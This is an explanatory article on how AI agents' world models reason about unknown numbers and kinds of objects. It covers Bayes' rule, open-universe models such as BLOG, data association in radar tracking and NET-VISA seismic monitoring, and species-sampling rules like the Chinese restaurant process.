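# Reasoning about unknown numbers and kinds of objects in agent world models

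## What a world model assumes about what exists

A world model is an agent's internal description of what exists in its surroundings, how they change, and what the agent can expect to observe. "Agent" here means anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a robot or a game-playing program. The agent uses the model to predict the results of an action before taking it. Every world model has an ontology, which is the set of objects, kinds, properties and relations it can represent. Designers have usually fixed this set in advance, so the agent can be unsure only about things in it. Real environments often contain objects that nobody has counted and species that nobody has described, and sometimes things that the agent's categories don't describe correctly. Logicians, statisticians, philosophers, economists and AI researchers have studied how an agent should reason and act in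 such conditions.

*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) traces the idea of a world model to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world and try out actions on them. The term now covers very different systems, including video generators, and the paper finds no consensus on its definition. The survey *World Models* (2026) also finds no consensus, and recommends separating predictive world models, which forecast future states given the agent's actions, from generative simulators, which produce realistic sensory data and may be useless for planning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) adopts a broad definition that includes both. Questions about what exists are easiest to state for predictive models.

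A survey robot might be given the job of keeping the plants on a small island alive. It can water plants, fence them off, and trap and release insects. It has a map and a list of several hundred tagged plants. It does not know how many beetles live on the island, and it keeps finding insects of species missing from its records. Those records also classify lichen as a plant, as botanists did until the 1860s.

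The standard model for such a problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In Zhu's account, the environment has a set of possible states. At each step the agent receives an observation, which usually reveals only part of the current state, and chooses an action. The next state depends on the current state and the action, with some randomness. A reward function assigns a number to each state-action pair, and the agent looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward. More generally, a utility function scores each outcome by how well it meets the agent's goal. For the robot, the utility might be the number of plants alive at the end of the year.

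The agent's beliefs and its goal are both defined over that set of states, so whoever writes down the set decides what can exist in the model. If the states describe only the tagged plants, no state contains an untagged seedling. The goal has the same limits, and de Blanc (2011) warned in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* that it may stop being well defined when the agent changes its ontology.

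### Possible worlds and Bayes' rule

A possible world is one complete way things could be, as far as the model's vocabulary can express it. Russell, in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, suggests thinking of it as a data structure that settles whether any given assertion is true. In the simplest case, a world is a list of answers to yes-or-no questions. If the robot cares only about whether each of two ferns is alive, there are four worlds. A probability model gives each world a number from 0 to 1, and the numbers must add up to 1. The probability of a statement is the total for the worlds in which it is true. If the robot gives 0.7 to "both alive" and 0.1 to each of the other three worlds, the probability that the first fern is alive is 0.7 + 0.1 = 0.8.

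When evidence arrives, the agent drops every world that conflicts with it to zero and scales up the rest by a common factor until they again sum to 1. The factor is common, as Lin (2022), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, explains, because evidence that is true in two worlds gives no reason to favour one of them, so the ratio between them should stay as it was. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, this procedure yields Bayes' rule:

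P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, and P(h | e) is the posterior, its probability afterwards. P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true.

Suppose a gully holds either 10 beetles or 40, and the robot considers the two equally likely. It has marked five of the beetles with paint. It then catches a beetle at random, and the beetle is unpainted. The chance of this is 5/10 if there are 10 beetles and 35/40 if there are 40. Multiplying each by the prior of 1/2 gives 0.25 and 0.4375. Their sum, 0.6875, is P(e), the overall probability of catching an unpainted beetle. The posterior probability that there are 40 beetles is 0.4375 / 0.6875, or about 0.64.

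### Closed and open universes

The worlds in the gully example differ in how many beetles they contain. Many formal systems do not permit this because they work in a closed universe, where every world contains the same objects. A closed universe results from two assumptions. The unique names assumption is that different names refer to different objects, and the domain closure assumption is that only the named objects exist. Reiter (1981), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Database Theory*, argued that a database is a logical theory with both assumptions built in. Reiter added a third, the closed world assumption, under which any positive fact that does not follow from the database counts as false. Despite its similar name, this assumption concerns which facts hold rather than which objects exist.

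In an example from Russell, a system has two facts, that William's father is Bill and that Junior's father is Bill. A database query for the number of Bill's children returns two, because the unique names assumption rules out William and Junior being the same child, and domain closure rules out an unmentioned third child. First-order logic, the standard logic of objects and relations, includes neither assumption by default, so Bill could have any number of children from one up.

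The two assumptions also greatly shrink the set of possible worlds. Take a language with two names, A and B, and one relation that may or may not hold between any two objects. Under both assumptions, there are exactly two objects and so four ordered pairs, since an object can stand in the relation to itself. The relation holds or fails for each pair, which makes 2⁴ = 16 worlds. Without the assumptions, A and B may name the same object and there may be any number of unnamed objects, so there are infinitely many worlds.

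Databases have good reason to assume that different names refer to different objects. In *Equality*, a section of their AI textbook, Poole and Mackworth (2023) describe a student who needs two science electives and has passed math302 and psyc303. The student has passed two courses only if those are different courses. Without the assumption, someone would have to state that each pair of courses is different, which takes n(n − 1)/2 statements for n courses, or 124,750 for 500 courses. Poole and Mackworth also note that the assumption can be wrong, since Clark Kent and Superman may be the same person, as may the delivery people who came at 8 a.m. and 1 p.m.

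A closed universe is reasonable when an institution names the objects and keeps a full list of them, as a university does for its courses. The robot's tagged plants come close to meeting this condition, but the beetles do not. The beetles are the more typical case because, as Russell puts it, "real objects seldom wear unique identifiers". An open universe drops the two assumptions, so possible worlds differ in which objects they contain. Open-universe probability models provide the extra formalism needed to define probabilities over such varied worlds.

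### Four kinds of ignorance

An agent may not know the state of objects already on its list. The robot may not know whether fern 7 is dry or whether beetles have damaged it. In *Statistical Relational Artificial Intelligence*, from an earlier edition of the textbook, Poole and Mackworth use the term "relational uncertainty" for doubt about whether a relation holds between given individuals. A model with a closed universe can represent this doubt, because it can assign a probability to any statement about the named objects.

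An agent that is unsure how many objects exist, or which observations are of the same object, needs an open-universe model even when the kind of object is familiar. The robot already has a concept of a beetle, but it needs probabilities for "there are 40 beetles in the gully" and "the beetle in this morning's trap is the one from yesterday". A closed-universe model fixes the number of beetles before any trapping starts, and if the two catches have separate names, the probability that they are the same beetle is zero. Poole and Mackworth mention a medical version, in which a clinic must decide whether today's patient is the same person as yesterday's, when the patient may be lying to get drugs.

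An object that does not exist has no properties, so "beetle 38 is hungry" is neither true nor false in a world with ten beetles. The model can give a probability to "there is a hungry beetle in the gully", or to beetle 38 being hungry given that beetle 38 exists. It can also be unclear which object a description refers to. Poole and Mackworth imagine an agent looking for an apartment for Sam and her son Chris, where Sam's opinion depends on the size of her room and the colour of Chris's. The rooms are not labelled as Sam's or Chris's, so it is not obvious how the agent should update on seeing a large green room.

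The robot will also meet new kinds that fit a template it already has. Its record for an insect species always has the same fields, such as size, season, and the plants the insect eats. Although the robot can't refer to an undescribed species by name, it can assign probabilities to claims such as "the next insect I catch will belong to a species not in my records" and "if so, that species eats ferns". It bases those probabilities on what it has learned about insect species in general.

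Finally, there are possibilities the agent cannot express. Philosophers and economists call this condition unawareness. Suppose the robot's records treat every specimen as one organism belonging to one kind. Then no possible world built from those records contains a specimen made up of two organisms from different branches of life. The agent assigns probabilities to sets of possible worlds, and no set corresponds to this possibility, so the agent cannot assign it any probability. Even a probability of zero requires a statement the agent can formulate. Standard Bayesian theory requires the probabilities of the listed worlds to sum to 1, which amounts to certainty that the list is complete. Lin describes a weaker version that permits an agent to have no degree of belief in some propositions.

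### How lichens left the plants

Botanists were once in roughly the robot's position. Until the 1860s they generally classed lichens as a separate group of plants. Some microscopists, including George Thwaites in 1849, had reported that the green cells inside lichens looked like free-living algae, but most botanists took the cells for the lichen's own reproductive organs. In 1866 Anton de Bary suggested that certain gelatinous lichens might be algae penetrated by a parasitic fungus. *Lichens redefined as complex ecosystems* (Hawksworth and Grube, 2020) credits Simon Schwendener with the basic recognition, in 1867, that lichens are a partnership of fungus and alga. In some lichens the photosynthetic partner is a cyanobacterium instead. *Symbiosis is woman*, an article on women scientists in the field, explains that biologists now classify each partner within its own group.

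Lichen specialists opposed Schwendener's hypothesis for more than twenty years. One objection was that parasites sicken their hosts, whereas the algae in a lichen look healthy. The botanists had the words "fungus", "alga" and "parasite", and they understood the hypothesis well enough to reject it. But in 1867 they lacked a general term for two species living together, whatever the effect of one on the other. Albert Bernhard Frank introduced one, "Symbiotismus", in 1876, and Hawksworth and Grube point out that he introduced it for lichens. A year later Ernst Stahl reported growing lichens in the laboratory by combining the appropriate fungi and algae.

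The new category "pair of organisms" would not be enough for the robot, because a lichen may have more than two partners. In 2016 Toby Spribille and colleagues found yeasts in the outer layer of many lichens and proposed them as a further partner. A later survey of 339 lichen species detected the yeasts in only 2.7 per cent, though Hawksworth and Grube caution that its method may have been less sensitive. They would rather set aside the argument over the number of partners and define a lichen as a self-sustaining ecosystem formed by a fungus, one or more photosynthetic partners and an indeterminate number of other microscopic organisms. They add that each organism keeps its own name but the association as a whole has none.

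### Realizability

An agent can also go wrong with a possibility it has words for, by giving it a prior of zero. Bayes' rule then keeps it at zero whatever the evidence:

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × 0 / P(e) = 0

(If every hypothesis gave the evidence probability zero, P(e) is zero as well and the rule gives no answer.)

Suppose the gully holds 1,000 beetles, five of them painted, but the robot allows only for 10 or 40 beetles. It catches twenty, one at a time, and releases each without painting it. None of the twenty has paint on it, as one would expect when so few are painted. Each catch multiplies the odds of 40 against 10 by 1.75, so after twenty catches the robot puts them at more than 70,000 to 1 and is almost certain of a wrong number. The probability of twenty unpainted catches is about 0.90 if there are 1,000 beetles and 0.07 if there are 40.

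The robot's prior fails a condition that learning theorists call realizability. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) defines realizability as the requirement that the prior assign nonzero probability to the environment that actually generates the observations. Game theorists say that a prior meeting this condition contains a "grain of truth".

Bayesian reasoning is still somewhat useful without the condition. Demski and Garrabrant treat each hypothesis as an expert, with its prior as the agent's degree of trust in it. The agent's probability for any sequence of evidence is at least the expert's prior times the expert's probability for that sequence. So if we score predictions by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, the agent's total score can fall behind an expert's by at most log(1/prior). For a prior of 1/2, that is one bit over the robot's whole working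 life. There is no such limit for an expert with prior zero, because 1/prior has no finite value.

The bound covers only predictions. If the truth is missing from the prior, the posterior can oscillate forever, and the agent's stated probabilities may not match actual frequencies. The agent may also produce poor estimates of hidden quantities, such as the robot's beetle count, and fail to identify causes.

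Even AIXI, the best-known attempt at an agent whose prior leaves nothing out, excludes some environments. AIXI is a theoretical agent that no computer could run, and it considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI itself is not in that class, so an environment that contains a second AIXI is not in it either, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) analyses a variant of AIXI that lacks realizability because the process that picks its actions lies outside its own class of hypotheses. That paper still proves some positive results for the variant, so losing realizability removes a guarantee but does not show that the agent must do badly. Demski and Garrabrant say that nobody knows whether AIXI acts well without realizability, since the existing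 proofs about its actions all assume it.

Their main worry is the agent's size relative to its environment. AIXI gets its guarantees by being far larger than the environment it reasons about. A robot on an island is a small part of its environment and cannot hold in memory every way the island could be, so they conclude that such an agent must be able to think of new possibilities after it starts work.

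## How many objects there are and which is which

An open-universe model of the beetles in the robot's gully can have infinitely many possible worlds, so its designers can't list every world with its probability. Instead, they describe a random process that generates worlds, and the probability of a world is the probability that the process generates it.

Milch, Marthi and colleagues (2005) introduced BLOG (Bayesian logic), a language for describing such processes. Each BLOG model defines exactly one probability distribution, even over worlds with unlimited numbers of objects, as long as no variable depends on itself through a chain of other variables.

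### Building a world object by object

BLOG extends Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from its "parents", the variables that directly influence it. A table gives each variable's probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. In an example by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a burglary or an earthquake can set off the alarm in a house. These three yes-or-no variables, burglary, earthquake and alarm, make eight possible worlds. To generate a world, one draws a value for each variable, parents first. The world's probability is the product of the probabilities of those values.

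A Bayesian network has a fixed set of variables. A network for a whole district needs a burglary variable and an alarm variable for every house, so its designer must know how many houses there are. BLOG removes this requirement with two kinds of statement. A dependency statement gives the distribution of a property for every object of a type. A number statement gives the distribution of the number of objects of a type, so the generative process can add objects to the world as well as set their properties. Russell uses both to extend Pearl's burglar alarm example to an unknown number of geological fault regions, each with an unknown number of houses.

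| Statement | Meaning |
|---|---|
| #Region ~ UniformInt(1, 3) | There are one, two or three regions, with probability 1/3 each |
| #House(FaultRegion = r) ~ UniformInt(0, 4) | Region r has between zero and four houses, with probability 1/5 for each number |
| Earthquake(r) ~ Bernoulli(0.002) | Each region has an earthquake with probability 0.002 |
| Burglary(h) ~ Bernoulli(0.003) | Burglars enter each house with probability 0.003 |
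| Alarm(h) ~ a table | The alarm sounds with probability 0.9 after a burglary and an earthquake, 0.8 after a burglary alone, 0.4 after an earthquake alone and 0.01 after neither |

These statements allow a finite but large number of worlds. A house has four possible states, since there is or isn't a burglary and the alarm is sounding or silent. A region with k houses has 4^k combinations of house states, and twice as many once we include whether there is an earthquake. Adding these up for zero to four houses gives 2 × (1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256) = 682 states for a region. With one to three regions, the total is 682 + 682² + 682³ = 317,680,374 worlds.

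One possible world has two regions, no earthquakes and one house in each region. The house in region 1 is not burgled and its alarm does not sound, while the house in region 2 is burgled and its alarm sounds. The probability of this world is the product of 1/3 for the number of regions, 0.998 for each region having no earthquake, 0.2 for each region having one house, 0.997 × 0.99 for the first house and 0.003 × 0.8 for the second. This comes to about 0.0000315, or 1 in 32,000. The most probable world has one region with no earthquake and no houses, and its probability is 1/3 × 0.998 × 0.2, or about 0.067.

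In the second line of the table, FaultRegion is an origin function. It links each house to the region that generated it, and BLOG stores this origin as part of the house's identity, as in "the third house of the second region". If BLOG did not record each house's region, a world with three regions and six houses could arise in 19 ways, one for each way to split the houses among the regions with at most four in each. Finding the probability of that world would mean adding the probabilities of all 19. With origins recorded, the 19 cases are different worlds. Exactly one sequence of random choices leads to each world, so its probability is a single product.

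The limits in these number statements keep the set of worlds finite. A designer can also choose a distribution with no upper limit, such as the Poisson distribution, which gives the number k a probability of e^(−μ) μ^k / k!, where μ is the average. The robot, which ruled out 1,000 beetles when it allowed only for 10 or 40, would no longer do so. But with μ = 25, the probability of 1,000 beetles is below 10^(−1180), so low that the robot would need more than 20,000 catches before it favoured 1,000 beetles over 40. A distribution over orders of magnitude can make 1,000 beetles much more probable. If it is centred on 25 and has a standard deviation of one factor of ten, 1,000 beetles is only 1.6 standard deviations from the middle.

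### Two readings from an urn

Evidence about an object's colour can change an agent's beliefs about how many objects there are and which is which. In one example, an urn holds one ball or two, with equal probability, and each ball is blue or green with equal probability. The agent draws a ball, reads its colour with a sensor that is wrong 20 per cent of the time, puts the ball back and draws again. The readings are blue, then green. If the sensor never made errors, there would have to be two balls. Because it does, the agent has to compare the following cases.

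| Case | Prior | Probability of "blue, then green" | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ball | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Two balls, same ball drawn twice | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| Two balls, each drawn once | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

When both draws give the same ball, one reading must be right and the other wrong, so the probability of the readings is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 whatever the ball's colour. When the draws give different balls, the colours are independent and each reading is equally likely to be blue or green, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Multiplying the probability of the readings in each case by that case's prior probability and adding the products gives 0.1825, the overall probability of the readings. The probability of two balls rises from 0.5 to (0.04 + 0.0625) / 0.1825, or about 0.56. The probability that both draws gave the same ball falls from 0.75 to (0.08 + 0.04) / 0.1825,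 or about 0.66. If both readings had been blue, these probabilities would have moved the other way, to about 0.46 and 0.80.

Li and Russell (2014), in *The BLOG Language Reference*, run a larger version. Their urn holds one to four balls, and the readings of eight draws alternate between blue and green. The model has 282,135,040 worlds. The software gave probabilities of 0.077 for one ball, 0.275 for two, 0.307 for three and 0.341 for four. The exact values are 0.077, 0.269, 0.313 and 0.341, and the differences are sampling error. Given the readings, the probability that the first two draws gave the same ball fell from 0.52 to 0.29.

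Eight alternating readings are strong evidence against a single ball but barely distinguish three balls from four. If the model allowed for more balls, the probability of these readings would keep rising slowly with the number of balls. The readings are therefore no evidence against the urn holding a million balls, and any upper limit has to come from the prior. Painting beetles helps the robot limit its estimate of how many there are, because catching a painted beetle again is evidence that there are few.

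### Radar blips and citations

Data association is the problem of working out which observation came from which object. Each turn of a radar dish produces a set of unlabelled blips. If ten aircraft each cause one blip per turn, there are 10! = 3,628,800 ways to match the blips from one turn with those from the next. Real radar also misses some aircraft and shows some blips where there are no aircraft, and aircraft enter and leave the area.

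In Russell's model of radar tracking, the number of aircraft that enter at each time step has a Poisson distribution. An aircraft in flight moves by a fixed rule with random disturbances, and at each step it has a fixed probability of leaving. It causes a blip with a probability that depends on its state, and the blip's position is the aircraft's position plus measurement error. False alarms have a separate number statement and can appear anywhere in the region. Each blip's origin consists of a time and a source aircraft, and the source is empty for a false alarm. Two blips come from the same aircraft if they share a source aircraft, so the agent can treat data association as an ordinary query.

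Computing exact answers is provably intractable, but approximate methods usually work well. Russell argues for a general language because it lets a designer handle complications, such as aircraft flying in formation, with small changes to the model instead of a new mathematical derivation. If objects can influence one another's paths, an agent can infer the existence of an object it has not directly observed, as astronomers inferred Neptune's from the motion of Uranus.

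Databases of academic papers have a similar problem with text. A citation contains no code that identifies the paper, and people misspell names and get titles wrong. In 2002 the search engine CiteSeer listed more than 120 distinct books by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who are best known for one textbook. Russell's citation model starts with the number of researchers, which has a distribution over orders of magnitude centred on 1,000. One in five researchers is a professor. Professors typically write about 30 papers and other researchers about 10. For each citation, the model picks a paper at random and combines the author's name and the title into a string that may contain errors.

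The computer infers the papers and authors from the citation strings alone. A version that allowed several authors per paper, trained without labelled examples, had an error rate two to three times lower than CiteSeer's on four standard test sets. The model also parses each string more accurately when a paper has many citations. If it is unclear in one string where the author's name ends and the title begins, the other strings can resolve the ambiguity because they all refer to the same author and title.

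### Listening for nuclear tests

The CTBTO, the organisation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, runs a worldwide network of stations that monitor for nuclear explosions. Software combines their signals into a list of events, which human analysts then correct. This is another data association problem, in which up to 90 per cent of the detections are false. The automated system in use when Arora, Russell and Sudderth wrote *NET-VISA* (2013) missed nearly a third of events in the relevant range of magnitudes, and about half of the events it reported were spurious.

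NET-VISA, their alternative, is an open-universe model of how seismic events cause detections. Events occur at random, averaging 4.6 an hour. Their depths are uniformly distributed down to 700 km, and each additional unit of magnitude makes an event ten times rarer. Each event can send out 14 types of wave. The probability that a station detects a given type depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance from the station. Each station also produces false detections at its own rate, and a strong signal can trigger further detections in its tail. Most of the model's parameters come from past data.

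Earlier methods located an event using only the stations that had detected it. NET-VISA also uses the stations that detected nothing, since a large event near a working station should have produced a signal. The model's prior for event locations comes mostly from a map of past earthquakes. A bomb may go off where there has never been an earthquake, so the designers gave a weight of 0.001 to a uniform distribution over the globe. Russell reports that the model's estimated location for North Korea's nuclear test of 12 February 2013 was 0.75 km from the tunnel entrance.

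Arora and colleagues compared the two systems on seven days of data held out of training, scoring both against the analysts' final bulletin. They set NET-VISA so that its share of false events was no larger than the older system's.

| Magnitude | Events | Missed by older system | Missed by NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 36 | 50.0% | 11.1% |
| 3–4 | 558 | 33.5% | 12.0% |
| Above 4 | 164 | 13.4% | 7.9% |
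| Unknown | 74 | 35.1% | 16.2% |
| All | 832 | 30.3% | 11.5% |

NET-VISA improved most on the older system where there was least data. When stations surrounded an event on all sides, both systems found every event. When all the detecting stations lay in roughly the same direction, the older system missed 51 per cent and NET-VISA missed 23 per cent. In a larger comparison in Russell, covering 27,294 events of magnitude 3 to 4 in 2009, the official automated bulletin missed 27.4 per cent and NET-VISA missed 11.1 per cent.

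The analysts' bulletin is an imperfect standard. Analysts start from the older system's output, which may bias the comparison in that system's favour. NET-VISA, however, can use auxiliary stations to propose new events and the older system can't, which Arora and colleagues call a slight advantage. Dense regional networks provide a more independent check, and Russell reports that, measured against them, NET-VISA finds up to 50 per cent more real events than the analysts' final bulletins. *Evaluation and comparison of the results of the NET-VISA seismic event association*, which used international and Chinese bulletins as standards, found NET-VISA generally better, though it missed some events the older method had detected.

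Analysts have used NET-VISA to supplement the older bulletin since January 2018. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the organisation's working group on verification agreed in 2025 to replace the older bulletin with the NET-VISA bulletin as the starting point for analysts' work. The report describes this change as a plan. Analysts will still review events before they enter the final bulletin.

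### Searching among the worlds

To answer a query exactly, a computer would add up the probabilities of all the worlds that fit the evidence. For the small urn, that is a sum of three products. The radar model has infinitely many worlds, and each world is infinite because the model defines aircraft positions at every future time.

BLOG's algorithms work with partial worlds. A partial world assigns values only to the variables relevant to the evidence and the query, plus the parents of those variables, their parents, and so on. It represents all the complete worlds that agree with it. In the radar model, the computer can ignore positions after the last observation if the query doesn't involve them. In an urn with a thousand balls, it can ignore the colours of the balls that weren't drawn, though it still needs a value for the number of balls.

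The simplest method is rejection sampling, in which the computer generates partial worlds from the model, throws away those that conflict with the evidence, and counts the answers in the rest. Ferris notes in *BLOG*, a set of slides on the 2005 paper, that this method shows that BLOG queries can be answered in principle, but that it is very slow. For Li and Russell's urn, only about 1 in 470 generated worlds would match the eight observed readings. With forty alternating readings, the computer would keep fewer than one in a trillion.

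Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) wastes less computation. The computer starts from a world that fits the evidence and takes a random walk among such worlds. At each step it proposes a change and decides whether to accept it by comparing the probabilities of the old and new worlds. In the small urn, the joint probability of the readings and a world with a single blue ball is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04. For a world with two balls, where the agent draws ball 1 (blue) and then ball 2 (green), it is 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.02. If the computer proposes moves between these two worlds equally often in each direction, it always accepts the move to the one-ball world and accepts the reverse move half the time, so it spends twice as long in the one-ball world. Over a long walk through all the worlds, the share of time it spends in two-ball worlds approaches 0.56.

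The moves can add or remove objects and change which object an observation came from. The two-ball world above can also be numbered the other way, with the green ball as 1 and the blue ball as 2. Because n interchangeable objects can be numbered in n! ways, BLOG's algorithm treats these numberings as one world and corrects the probabilities to match. Russell reports that the algorithm converges on the right answer for every well-formed model under the usual technical conditions, such as the walk being able to reach every relevant world.

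Convergence can take far too long. Suppose the walk through the citation model reaches a world that treats two similar papers as one. To separate them, the computer must create a new paper, but a title drawn at random will almost never match the paper's citations, so the computer will reject nearly every such proposal. A programmer can avoid this by designing a proposal that copies a title from the citations. Russell says that most real applications need such special-purpose proposals. Arora, Braz and colleagues (2012), in *Gibbs Sampling in Open-Universe Stochastic Languages*, also found general methods for open-universe models far less efficient than those for more restricted languages. They adapted a standard form of MCMC to partial worlds and obtained large speedups on several test cases. Compiling code for a specific model has made BLOG more than 100 times faster in some experiments,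 but in 2014 Russell still considered general inference too slow.

NET-VISA searches for the single most probable explanation of the detections rather than using MCMC. Its algorithm proposes new events, adjusts them, reassigns detections and deletes events that no longer improve the explanation. In experiments by Arora and colleagues, this search was faster and more accurate than simple MCMC, though a week of data still took 4.5 days on one processor core. They acknowledge that looking for only one explanation is not fully Bayesian.

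The most probable explanation can be misleading about how many objects there are. In the small urn, the two most probable worlds each contain one ball, blue in one world and green in the other, and each has a posterior probability of 0.22. But the urn is more likely to contain two balls than one, because the 16 two-ball worlds have a total probability of 0.56.

### Objects that should make no difference

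Other researchers have combined logic and probability by attaching numbers to logical sentences. A list of probabilities for sentences usually fits many different distributions, so some further rule has to pick one. Markov logic networks pick one by giving each sentence a weight. If a sentence applies to every beetle, each beetle that satisfies it multiplies a world's score by a fixed factor set by its weight. The probability of a world is its score divided by the total score of all worlds.

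Such networks are popular for relational data, but Russell points out that weights trained on one number of objects do not carry over to another, and that adding irrelevant objects can change the answer to a query by any amount.

Suppose the only sentence is "if this beetle is hungry, there is a drought", with a factor of 3. In a drought, the sentence is true whether or not the beetle is hungry, so the two possibilities have a total score of 3 + 3 = 6. Without a drought, the sentence is true only if the beetle is not hungry, so the total is 3 + 1 = 4. Each beetle therefore multiplies the odds of a drought by 6/4 = 1.5, even if nobody has looked at it. The probability of a drought is 0.6 with one beetle and about 0.98 with ten.

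In BLOG, the designer would give the drought its own probability and make each beetle's hunger depend on it. The probabilities of "hungry" and "not hungry" add up to 1 with or without a drought, so including an unobserved beetle doesn't change the probability of a drought. The robot needs this property because it is unsure how many beetles there are. Otherwise, the probability it gave to a drought would depend on how many unseen beetles its model included.

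### Unknown objects of known types

All these models can represent uncertainty about which objects exist, but their designers specified the types of object in advance. In the version of BLOG that Li and Russell describe, every object has exactly one type, and there is no hierarchy of types. The radar model can infer an aircraft that nobody listed beforehand, but it has no type for balloons, so it would have to treat a balloon's blips as a strange aircraft or a series of false alarms. NET-VISA classes each detection as a wave from a seismic event, the tail of an earlier signal, or noise, so it has to put any signal its designers did not foresee into one of those three classes.

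Learning from data does not remove this limit. If a designer leaves a quantity such as the rate of earthquakes unspecified, ordinary Bayesian inference will estimate it. Inventing new properties and relations is harder, and Russell wrote in 2014 that little was known about how to make it computationally feasible.

The designer of the island robot could declare "species" as a type, give it a number statement, and assign each insect to a species. The robot could then be unsure how many species live on the island. The designer would have to choose distributions for the number of species and for how common each one is, without having counted either. Any species the robot inferred would have only the properties the designer had written for the type.

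## How likely the next thing is to be of a new kind

The island robot has now recorded 100 insects in the gully. It can tell whether two insects belong to the same species, but it has no list of the species that live there. The 100 insects belong to 30 species, 12 of which appeared exactly once. To decide whether to keep trapping, the robot needs the probability that the next insect will belong to a species it has not seen. Statisticians call this the sampling-of-species problem, and their rules give answers from 0.01 to 0.19 for this sample.

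### Why Laplace's rule needs a list

The classical method is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession. If there are t possible kinds, and kind j has turned up n_j times in n observations, the probability that the next observation is of kind j is

(n_j + 1) / (n + t)

In effect, the rule adds one imaginary sighting of every possible kind. If the robot assumes that its 30 species are the only ones, their probabilities add up to 130/130, so a new species has probability 0. If it assumes 40, the ten unseen species together get 10/140, or 0.07. If it assumes 1,000, the unseen species get 970/1,100, or 0.88. So the answer depends mostly on t, which the robot doesn't know. Zabell (1992), in *Predicting the Unpredictable*, adds that assuming infinitely many kinds doesn't solve the problem, because they cannot all have the same probability.

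In 1838 the mathematician Augustus De Morgan proposed adding a catch-all category for species not yet observed and giving it a probability of 1/(n + t + 1), where n is the number of sightings so far and t is the number of species known before sampling starts. For a robot that starts with no known species, the chance of a new species after 100 sightings is 1/101, or about 0.01.

De Morgan's justification was unclear, but Zabell shows that an urn produces exactly these probabilities. The urn starts with one black ball and a ball of a different colour for each known species. Each coloured ball drawn goes back with another of the same colour, while the black ball goes back with a ball of a new colour. This proves that the rule is consistent, though many other rules would be too.

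### Probabilities for groupings

The robot cannot name an undescribed species in advance, but it can assign probabilities to patterns of "same" and "different". Suppose that in five sightings the third insect is the same species as the first, the fifth is the same as the second, and the fourth matches none of the others. The sightings then form the groups {1, 3}, {2, 5} and {4}. Such a division is called a partition, and it contains no species names.

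Exchangeability is the assumption that the order of the observations does not affect their joint probability. For partitions, it means that any two partitions with the same group sizes are equally probable. Five sightings can be partitioned in 52 ways, and 15 of these have two pairs and a single, so those 15 must be equally probable. Zabell reports that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap considered basing a theory of induction on the relation "belongs to the same species as", but put the idea aside as too complex for the time.

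John Kingman proved in 1978 that an agent with exchangeable beliefs about partitions reasons as if a set of abundances (how common the most common species is, the second most common, and so on) were first picked at random, and each sighting were then drawn independently according to them. Some of the probability may belong to species that appear once and never again. The agent therefore needs a prior over abundances, which it can have without knowing which species there are.

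### The Chinese restaurant process

Laplace's rule breaks down for long lists because every extra kind adds another imaginary sighting. Kingman's remedy was to hold the total fixed. If the imaginary sightings add up to a, each of the t kinds gets a/t, and the probability of kind j becomes (n_j + a/t) / (n + a). When the robot has seen K kinds, the t − K unseen ones have a total probability of

a(1 − K/t) / (n + a)

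As t grows without limit, K/t goes to zero. The chance of a new kind becomes a/(n + a), and the chance of a kind already seen n_j times becomes n_j/(n + a). With a = 1 and no kinds known in advance, this is De Morgan's rule.

Probabilists call it the Chinese restaurant process. Customers enter a restaurant one at a time, and each either joins an occupied table, with probability proportional to the number of people there, or starts a new one. The tables are species and the customers are sightings. Reordering the sightings doesn't change their probability. For example, the sequence "A, A, B" has probability 1 × 1/(1 + a) × a/(2 + a), and "A, B, A" has probability 1 × a/(1 + a) × 1/(2 + a), which is the same.

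With a = 5, the robot's chance of a new species is 5/105, or about 0.05. The number of singletons, the species seen only once, does not affect this chance. The expected number of species in 100 sightings is 5/5 + 5/6 + … + 5/104, or about 16. The robot found 30, more than four standard deviations above that, so a = 5 was a poor choice. With a = 14, the process would produce an average of about 30 species, about 12 of them singletons, and the chance of a new species is 14/114, or 0.12.

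Balocchi, Favaro and Naulet (2022) explain in *Bayesian Nonparametric Inference for "Species-sampling" Problems* that, within a broad class of models, this rule is the only one in which the chance of a new kind depends on nothing in the data except the number of observations. With a fixed at 5, the chance would be 0.05 whether the robot had found 3 species or 90. An agent that is unsure of a can avoid this by learning a from the data.

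### The Pitman–Yor rule

The Pitman–Yor rule lets the number of kinds matter directly. It has a second parameter d, at least 0 and less than 1, and the chance of a new kind is

(a + dK) / (n + a)

The chance of a kind already seen n_j times is (n_j − d)/(n + a). In the urn, drawing the black ball now adds a new colour with weight 1 − d and increases the black ball's own weight by d, so each new kind makes another new kind more likely than it would otherwise have been. With n = 100, a = 5, d = 0.5 and K = 30, the chance of a new kind is 20/105, or about 0.19.

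In the Chinese restaurant process, the number of kinds grows like the logarithm of the number of sightings, n, while under the Pitman–Yor rule it grows faster, like n^d. With a = 5, the expected number of kinds under the Chinese restaurant process is 16 after 100 sightings and 39 after 10,000. Under Pitman–Yor with the same a and d = 0.5, it is 37 and about 450. The Pitman–Yor rule suits data such as word counts, in which rare kinds keep appearing. Balocchi and colleagues prove that, if the model is correct, d can be learned from enough data but a cannot be learned from any amount, so they advise caution about conclusions that depend on a.

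### Counting the singletons

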